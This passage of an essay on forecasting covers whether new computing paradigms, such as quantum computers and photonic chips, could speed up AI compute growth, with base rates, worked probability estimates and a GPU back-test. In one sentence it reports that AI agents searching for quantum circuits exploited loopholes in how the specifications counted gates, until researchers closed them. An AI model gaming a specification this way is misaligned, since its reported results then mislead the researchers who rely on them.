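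A second group got similar results by a different method. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues had language models propose circuits and a separate program check and score them. In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed significantly fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation. In the eighth, the search found a new design for a calculation in number theory. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes some of the gains as tenfold or more and concludes that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than expected. That conclusion is reasonable for chemistry and code-breaking, but none of the gains is in training AI models.

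Mathematics has changed even faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the yearly rate has risen at least 70-fold. On one day in October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so research that was too slow or dull for experts to attempt is now cheap.

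### What AI research changes in the base rates

AI is helping both new computing paradigms and the mainstream chips they compete with. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes faster classical methods for multiplying matrices, comparing texts and solving scheduling problems, as well as proofs that certain tasks are hard. AI also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

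The share of claimed quantum speedups that survive depends on whether good classical methods exist and how hard people have looked for them. AI changes only how thorough the search is, since more research cannot create a speedup that mathematics forbids. AI should expose weak claims sooner and also find real speedups sooner, so it is unclear whether the share that survives will rise or fall.

It is much clearer that the waiting times will shrink. About half of quantum advantage claims survived their first three years. If AI tripled the rate at which researchers find classical replies, half would be refuted within one year. Forecasters should therefore count serious attempts to refute a claim as well as the years since its publication. A claim that survives a month of intensive testing by leading AI systems may deserve more trust than an obscure one that nobody has challenged in five years.

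The incumbent also benefits sooner, because a better program for a GPU can be useful the same day. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to train and run machine-learned force fields about four times faster. Chemists use these models to simulate molecules, which is one of the most promising applications for quantum computers. The quantum programs may need up to 12 times fewer resources than before, but they can't be used until suitable hardware exists.

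AI can also move old programs onto chips that already exist. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used it to translate two functions of a particle-physics program from ordinary processors to GPUs. The translated functions ran about 14 and 24 times faster, including data transfer time, and one was 15% faster than an expert's GPU version. Jha and colleagues did not measure the gain for the whole program. If the function that sped up 24 times had accounted for a tenth of the running time, the whole program would run only 11% faster.

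This kind of work could also help new paradigms. Software is one of the main advantages of Nvidia's GPUs, and an AI system that can rewrite programs for a GPU might do the same for an unfamiliar chip. The hardware lottery would then be less of an obstacle than it was for TrueNorth. This is a good reason to raise the estimated chance of adoption for a chip that already works, but only a weak reason to raise it for a chip that doesn't work yet.

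People are still part of the process. Shirobokov and colleagues found that agents sometimes exploited loopholes in the specifications, such as in how the rules counted gates, and researchers had to close them. The agents also could not improve anything that a specification set in advance. An important theorem may also have no immediate use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Leech and colleagues rated the practical value of one of the most celebrated results, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, as "none".

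Physical work is harder to speed up than proofs. Suppose a new machine takes ten years to develop, five for design and five for building and testing. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five years. A forecaster who accepts the objection to base rates should therefore shorten the expected time for algorithms a great deal, but shorten it for hardware only as far as AI speeds up the slowest steps.

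Physical defects ruled out many earlier devices. AI might suggest better materials or designs, but someone still has to make the devices and test how long they last, though robots could eventually do that work too. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip design, and finally factories. If they are right, takeoff would begin on mainstream chips and would be more likely to produce a new computing paradigm than to result from one.

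## Estimating the probability of a new claim

To turn these counts into one probability, a forecaster must first choose a date and a size of effect. A suitable question for forecasts of takeoff is whether, by the end of 2031, a new machine will have raised the computing used for AI to at least ten times what mainstream chips alone would supply. The tenfold increase includes both the machine's speed and any extra spending it attracts. Outsiders could check the result, because at least nine-tenths of AI computing would run on the new machine.

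A tenfold lead in performance per dollar is modest next to the usual headlines, but mainstream chips will keep improving. If they continue at the recent rate of 49% a year, a new machine will need 73 times the performance per dollar of a chip on sale now to have a tenfold lead in five years.

### The rates side by side

Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century correction for small samples, already applied to new devices, estimates the success rate as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). The estimate stays above 0 for zero successes in 33 cases and below 1 for seven in seven, because such records don't prove that success is impossible or certain. The last column refers to the seven conditions for a sudden acceleration of AI.

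| Evidence | Outcome | Cases | Corrected rate | Condition it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum speedups with evidence of classical hardness | Not dequantized | 7 of 7 | 89% | 1, the gain is real |
| Quantum speedups without it | Not dequantized | 1 of 7 | 22% | 1, the gain is real |
| Quantum advantage experiments | Unmatched after three years | 3 of 9 | 36% | 1, the gain is real |
| Small quantum learning models | Clear lead in accuracy | 1 of 9 | 18% | 2, it covers work that AI uses |
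| Roadmap promises about hardware | Kept on time | 10 of 15 | 65% | 5, the hardware arrives |
| Roadmap promises about usefulness | Kept on time | 1 of 7 | 22% | 2 and 6, it is useful and beats the incumbent |
| New devices | Volume production | 5 of 33 | 17% | 5, the hardware arrives |
| New devices | Became mainstream | 0 of 33 | 3% | 6 and 7, it wins and spreads |
| Technology trends | Jump of at least 100 years | 12 of 38 | 33%, or about 0.1% a year | The whole claim |

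The correction pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. It raises a rate of 1 in 9 from 11% to 18%, and it would give a class with no cases a rate of 50%, which is far too high for most inventions. With fewer than about five cases, a forecaster should look for a broader class. For advantage experiments, the survival estimate of just under 50% is better than the 36% in the table because it also uses the younger claims.

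No count exists for the third and fourth conditions (getting data in and out, and working at useful sizes), so a forecaster has to calculate those for each machine.

Companies kept 65% of their hardware promises, the same rate as for all promises in the Quantum Outpost tracker, but only 17% of new devices reached volume production. These rates are consistent because a typical promise covers only the next step of a project, while a device has to survive every step. The 65% rate therefore suits a question about next year's chip, and the 17% rate suits one about the whole path to market.

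A new device is more likely to become mainstream than to cause a sudden jump in performance, because it can take over gradually, as the FinFET did. If ten current rivals each had an independent 3% chance of becoming mainstream, the chance that at least one did would be about 25%. Based on the broad record, the chance of a jump equal to ten or more years of progress in chip performance per dollar is only 1% to 4% per decade.

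### Multiplying the steps

The probability of the whole claim is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second if the first succeeds, times the probability of the third if the first two succeed, and so on. The formula is correct, but people often use the wrong numbers in it.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses as its main example the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 75%. A candidate who has passed four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and Silver didn't allow for that in his probabilities for the later stages.

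The same error can be large in technology forecasts. Suppose half of all claims come from excellent teams that pass each of five steps 90% of the time, and half from weak teams that pass each step 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying that across five steps gives a 3% chance of passing them all. The actual chance is 30%, because most teams that pass the first step are excellent. Forecasters can avoid the error by imagining that the earlier steps have succeeded and considering what that would reveal about the technology before they estimate the next step.

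Accounting for correlation between steps is hard even for people who know about the problem. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* reaches its forecast by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. A reader objected that the steps were correlated, since cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to come together. The forecasters agreed, but replied that they had already accounted for this in their 46% estimate for chip production, and that their unconditional estimate would have been far lower.

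Two further problems lower the estimate. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Using four or five broad steps instead of seven or more narrow ones limits this. A claim can also succeed by a route that skips a step. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention in Silver's last stage.

Forecasters should therefore estimate the probabilities of the other routes and add them, without counting the same success twice. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error of making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. As a check on the total, the broad record of jumps implies a 0.7% to 1.8% chance over five years that chip performance per dollar will jump by ten or more years of progress, from any source. A tenfold gain is a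 smaller jump, equal to 5.8 years of progress, so 1% to 4% is a reasonable estimate. If a forecaster's probabilities for all current claims add up to 20%, most of them are probably too high.

### Warning signs and favourable signs

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears with claims that hold up than with claims that fail. To use one, a forecaster converts the probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 17% is odds of 0.205, and a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.41, or a probability of 29%.

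Past cases allow a rough ratio for each of four signs. Seven of the eight quantum proposals that escaped dequantization came with evidence of classical hardness, but none of the six failures did. With Laplace's correction, these shares are 80% and 12.5%, a ratio of 6.4. The same method gives the other ratios.

| Sign | Cases | Outcome | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that classical computers must struggle | 14 quantum proposals | Not dequantized | 6.4 |
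| Comparison only with known classical methods | 14 quantum proposals | Not dequantized | 0.23 |
| Adapts the standard silicon transistor | 44 candidate devices | Volume production | 2.1 |
| Promises usefulness instead of a hardware specification | 22 roadmap promises | Kept on time | 0.29 |

If a forecaster starts from a row of the first table that already reflects a sign, they should not also apply the ratio for that sign.

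For the other warning signs, the cases don't support a ratio, and some signs call for a different kind of correction:

- **Outdated baseline.** Successful claims have this defect too. The 70-fold GPU speedup was relative to a dual-core processor, and Google compared its TPU with an ageing GPU. Since the sign appears with winners and losers alike, the forecaster should correct the claimed number and leave the odds alone.
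- **Uncounted data loading.** This also calls for a new calculation. In the earlier example of a quartic speedup, loading the data turned a break-even time of 0.02 seconds into six hours.
- **A task chosen to suit the machine.** All 21 advantage experiments had this feature, so it can't distinguish the ones that lasted. It does mean that success on the task says little about AI.
- **A metric the vendor invented.** IonQ's "algorithmic qubits" are the clearest case, and one case is too few for a ratio.
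- **A simulation in place of a large machine.** IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI* describes how Microsoft tested its optical computer with at most 4,096 weights, then used a digital model of it to simulate language models with billions of parameters. The model matched the hardware with over 99% accuracy at small sizes. That can't reveal what goes wrong when engineers build something over 200,000 times larger.
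- **A move into supplying the incumbent.** Lightmatter has put its photonic processor behind the job of connecting existing chips. PsiQuantum has made an optical switch for GPU networks, according to Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*. The prototype has eight ports, against 136 on Google's mirror-based switches. This can be good business, but it makes the GPU more valuable.

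The most persuasive favourable sign is that the new machine can run an existing AI workload from start to finish. GPUs and TPUs both did this before they were widely adopted. It doesn't guarantee success, because Lightmatter's processor also did it without a large gain over GPUs. Running only part of a workload is weaker evidence. For example, in November 2026 the photonics company Q.ANT presented a processor that performs Fourier transforms for a large language model, as part of a system that includes other hardware. A ratio of about 3 for a complete workload seems reasonable, but it is a judgment.

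Independent replication has to test the claim that matters. Repeating AlexNet's training did so, but repeating Extropic's simulations did not.

Existing factories and software help in a similar way. The ratio of 2.1 for adapted transistors is a rough guide to the value of existing factories. For software, the GPU's CUDA is a strong favourable case and TrueNorth is an unfavourable one, but nobody has fairly counted such cases.

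A purchase by a leading laboratory is valuable evidence if it is binding. OpenAI's non-binding agreement with Rain never led to a purchase, while Anthropic's plan to use up to a million TPUs followed years of large-scale use at Google. Partnerships are stronger evidence than non-binding agreements but weaker than binding purchases. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that Nvidia's chips would read users' prompts and Cerebras's would generate the replies. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) noted that the companies had named no benchmarks, power figures or customers. No one has yet made a large purchase of chips based on new physics.

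Many of these signs tend to occur together. For example, a chip made in a standard factory is also more likely to run standard software, so multiplying a separate ratio for each sign would exaggerate the evidence. Unless the signs have clearly different causes, a forecaster should use only the strongest one or two.

### Worked example: quantum oracle sketching

Zhao and colleagues proved that this method uses exponentially less memory on common data-analysis tasks, but a tenfold gain in AI compute requires much more than that.

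| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The memory theorem holds | 98% | 89% for speedups with evidence of hardness, raised because the proof needs no unproven assumption |
| Someone turns it into a large gain in running time, with data loading included | 6% | None of the 14 proposals has a proven gain of this kind, so 1/16 |
| The gain covers at least 90% of the work of leading AI models | 5% | Judgment |
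| A large and fast enough quantum computer exists by the end of 2031 | 10% | Judgment, starting from a one-third chance that IBM's Starling meets its specification by the end of 2029 |
| AI developers adopt it widely enough by then | 10% | Judgment, well above the 3% for new devices because the machine would already work |

The product is about 0.003%, or one in 33,000.

The second step is difficult because every sample needs at least one operation, so there can be little advantage over a classical computer that has enough memory. Zhao and colleagues extrapolate that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform even extremely large classical systems, but they compare only memory, not running time.

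Other routes could raise the estimate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a quantum computer might do many of the operations in the sketch in parallel and finish much sooner, because most of them can take place in any order. Memory could also become the main limit on AI. Allowing generously for such possibilities might multiply the estimate by ten, to one in 3,300.

A scientific demonstration is far more likely. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2031, a quantum computer will classify a real data set using provably less memory than any classical machine would need with the same samples. A 98% chance that the theorem holds, a 50% chance of about 60 good logical qubits and a 60% chance that a team gets the method to work on them multiply to about 29%. The 60% estimate is no higher because of practical obstacles that Markidis identified. Even if a programming language allows new samples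 during a run, the control hardware may not take them in fast enough. Processing a single sample can also require many operations, because selecting one data address may involve every qubit that stores the address.

### Worked example: a photonic chip

Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, is developing a chip that multiplies matrices with light. TechSpot reported the company's claim that the chip could perform 470 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, about ten times as many as Nvidia's Rubin GPU, while using similar power. Neurophos has raised $110 million but shipped nothing, and it plans its first systems for around 2028, according to Peddie's *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*.

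The advantage depends on precision. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Tulkas T100 Server* compares the ratings of a planned server containing eight of these chips with those of a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs from the generation before Rubin.

| | Neurophos server | Nvidia rack |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations a second | 2,000 quadrillion | 720 quadrillion |
| Sixteen-bit operations a second | 1.6 quadrillion | 360 quadrillion |
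| Power | 10 kW | 86 kW for the GPUs alone |

Per kilowatt, the server would be 24 times better at four-bit work and 26 times worse at sixteen-bit work. Many trained models can run at four bits, but developers have mostly trained them at higher precision. The published ratings are also inconsistent, since eight chips at 470 quadrillion operations would give 3,760 quadrillion, not the published 2,000.

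Memory bandwidth would also limit the chip. Peddie gives a planned bandwidth of 20 terabytes a second, enough to read 40 trillion four-bit weights each second. When a model generates text for one user, it uses each weight for about two operations per token (a word or part of a word). If all the weights have to come from this memory, the chip could then do only 0.08 quadrillion operations a second, or 0.02% of its rated speed. It would need to process nearly 6,000 tokens at once to reach that speed. Long prompts could provide that many, so Neurophos might find a role like Nvidia's in the partnership with Cerebras. But if reading prompts were half of the work, speeding it up could at most double the overall speed (Amdahl's law).

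The estimate for the first step starts from the 17% of new devices that reached volume production. According to Yole Group's *Can metamaterials revolutionize optical computing*, Neurophos can make one of its main components in standard silicon factories, but another needs a specialist process. This partial use of standard factories justifies only part of the 2.1 ratio for adapted transistors. Applying a ratio of 1.5 to the odds raises the probability from 17% to 24%. The new memories with forecast dates arrived two to six years late, if they arrived at all, and a similar delay would put the first Neurophos systems between 2030 and 2034. Halving the probability to account for this record gives 12%.

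| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production by the end of 2031 | 12% | Device record, adjusted as above |
| Roughly the advertised gain on complete AI models | 25% | 22% for promises about usefulness |
| A tenfold lead over the mainstream chips of 2031 | 10% | Judgment |
| Nine-tenths of AI computing runs on it by then | 10% | Judgment |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.03%, or one in 3,300. The third step has a low probability because the present design would not be enough even if it succeeded completely. If mainstream chips improve by 49% a year, a tenfold lead over Rubin shrinks to 4.5-fold in two years and 1.4-fold in five. That growth rate is for performance per dollar, while Neurophos emphasises power efficiency. If performance per watt grew by only 30% a year, the lead after five years would be 2.7-fold, still far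 short of tenfold.

A larger company could buy the technology and develop it faster, or cheap inference could attract much more spending. Doubling the estimate to allow for these routes gives 0.06%. There is a 3% chance that Neurophos delivers in volume roughly what it has advertised, which is the product of the probabilities of the first two steps. A forecaster can therefore consider the company a reasonable speculative investment without changing an AI forecast.

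### Would the procedure have dismissed the GPU?

At the end of 2009, a forecaster could have asked whether GPUs would increase AI compute tenfold by the end of 2014. Raina and colleagues had just reported their 70-fold speedup, and the 3% rate for new devices would not have applied.

At the time, a forecaster might plausibly have given a 90% chance that the gain was real for complete training runs, a 20% chance that neural networks would become the leading approach to AI, and a 70% chance that most leading laboratories would then adopt GPUs. The tenfold increase could come in two ways. GPUs might be ten times faster than well-tuned ordinary processors (30%), or better results might lead researchers to buy far more chips (40%). If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 58%, and multiplying this by the first three probabilities gives 7%. Excluding the possibility that researchers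 buy far more chips lowers the estimate to 4%.

GPUs passed the test, mainly because of increased spending. Once training compute began to grow faster, it reached ten times the old trend in under two and a half years. The chips' own performance advantage was probably less than tenfold. A sceptic who multiplied only the probabilities of the obvious steps would have left out much of what happened. Readers discussing *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly argued that forecasters should model jumps in investment separately from jumps in technology.

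A forecaster who ignored every claim below 10% would have dismissed the GPU, at 7%. Ranking the claims would have avoided this, because 7% is over a hundred times the estimate for Neurophos. The same figures give a 63% chance of a narrower claim, that most neural-network researchers would be using GPUs by 2014. Hindsight makes this test look better than it should, though, because few people in 2009 expected neural networks to become dominant. Replacing the 20% with 5% lowers the GPU estimate from 7% to 2%.

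Waiting for a visible jump in performance would not have helped forecasters either, since AI Impacts found that even AlexNet did not produce a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

The quantum recommendation system of 2016 is a test of the opposite kind, in which the procedure would have correctly rejected a forecast of a tenfold gain in AI compute by 2021. Recommendations were a small part of AI, so a forecaster might have given a 2% chance that the speedup would cover most AI work and a 0.5% chance that a suitable quantum computer with a large QRAM would exist in time. Even with an 83% chance that the speedup survived, the combined probability is about one in 12,000 before considering adoption.

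By 2016, researchers had made four earlier proposals of this kind for general tasks and dequantized none of them, so Laplace's correction gives the new claim a 5/6, or 83%, chance of surviving. That forecast would have been badly wrong, because Tang found a classical algorithm two years later. Its squared error is 0.69, where lower is better. The record of speedups without evidence of hardness, excluding the recommendation system itself, gives 25%, for a squared error of 0.06. A count of surviving claims is weak evidence until people have had time to refute them, and in 2016 three of the four earlier proposals were only three years old and had faced few serious attempts.

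Two back-tests are far too few to show whether the procedure's probabilities are accurate.

### Observations that should change a forecast quickly

Evidence about the least likely step can change the final estimate the most. If Starling met its full specification, the probability of the hardware step for quantum oracle sketching might rise from 10% to 50%, which would increase the final estimate fivefold. A proof that a quantum computer can train ordinary neural networks much faster, with data loading included, would raise the combined probability of the second and third steps from 0.3% to perhaps 50%, which would increase the estimate more than 150-fold.

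An independent test of a complete language model on a production chip would be the most useful new evidence about Neurophos. If the chip achieved the advertised gain, the probability of passing the first two steps would rise from 3% to more than 50%, and the overall estimate would rise from 0.03% to about 0.5%. A large binding order from a leading laboratory would raise the estimate further, because it would be evidence for the last step.

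Changes in how fast mainstream chips improve can matter as much as news about their rivals. If mainstream progress slowed to 10% a year, a rival with a tenfold lead would still be 6.2 times ahead after five years, even if it didn't improve.

Forecasters should also take missed dates into account. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) reported a promise to deliver useful quantum error correction in 2028, the year Neurophos plans its first systems, so forecasters will soon learn something about both. Claims about algorithms should be checked more often, because AI systems can now find a proof or a refutation within weeks.

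### How much weight a small probability deserves

In the earlier example of a four-year takeoff, a tenfold gain in compute at the start saved 12 months. Multiplying that by the 0.06% probability for Neurophos gives an expected saving of about five hours. A 2% chance from all sources combined gives about a week, or about three weeks if the gain is a thousandfold. None of these savings should noticeably move a forecaster's central estimate, though feedback from AI research could make the true effect larger.

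Even a small total should not be rounded to zero. Sevilla and Riedel used the historical rate of jumps as a rough estimate of the chance that their own extrapolation would fail, and forecasters should make the same allowance for AI. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year for a typical technology. For AI, it suggests a 30% chance that the technology jumps at all and about a 2% chance of a jump each year if it does, which comes to roughly 3% over five years. The essay's author based the adjustment for AI on forecasting experience, not a formal method, and noted that the figures might apply only while humans do the research. In AI Impacts' jump-prone sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

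The specific claims account for only a small part of a total probability of 1% to 4%. Most of it comes from inventions that nobody has announced, or from better algorithms for existing chips. A forecaster can include this as a small chance that takeoff will be at least a year shorter than expected, instead of shifting the whole forecast for each headline.

Estimates such as one in 3,300 are also less precise than they look. The cases don't provide enough evidence to distinguish one in 3,000 from one in 30,000, and a mistake in the reasoning may be more likely than either. When a decision depends on that difference, the cost of preparing is a better guide. At a probability of 0.1%, tracking a few hardware milestones is worth the cost, but delaying a large GPU purchase because a photonic chip might replace the GPUs is not. The threat of code-breaking justifies earlier and more expensive precautions,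 because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them whenever a quantum computer arrives.
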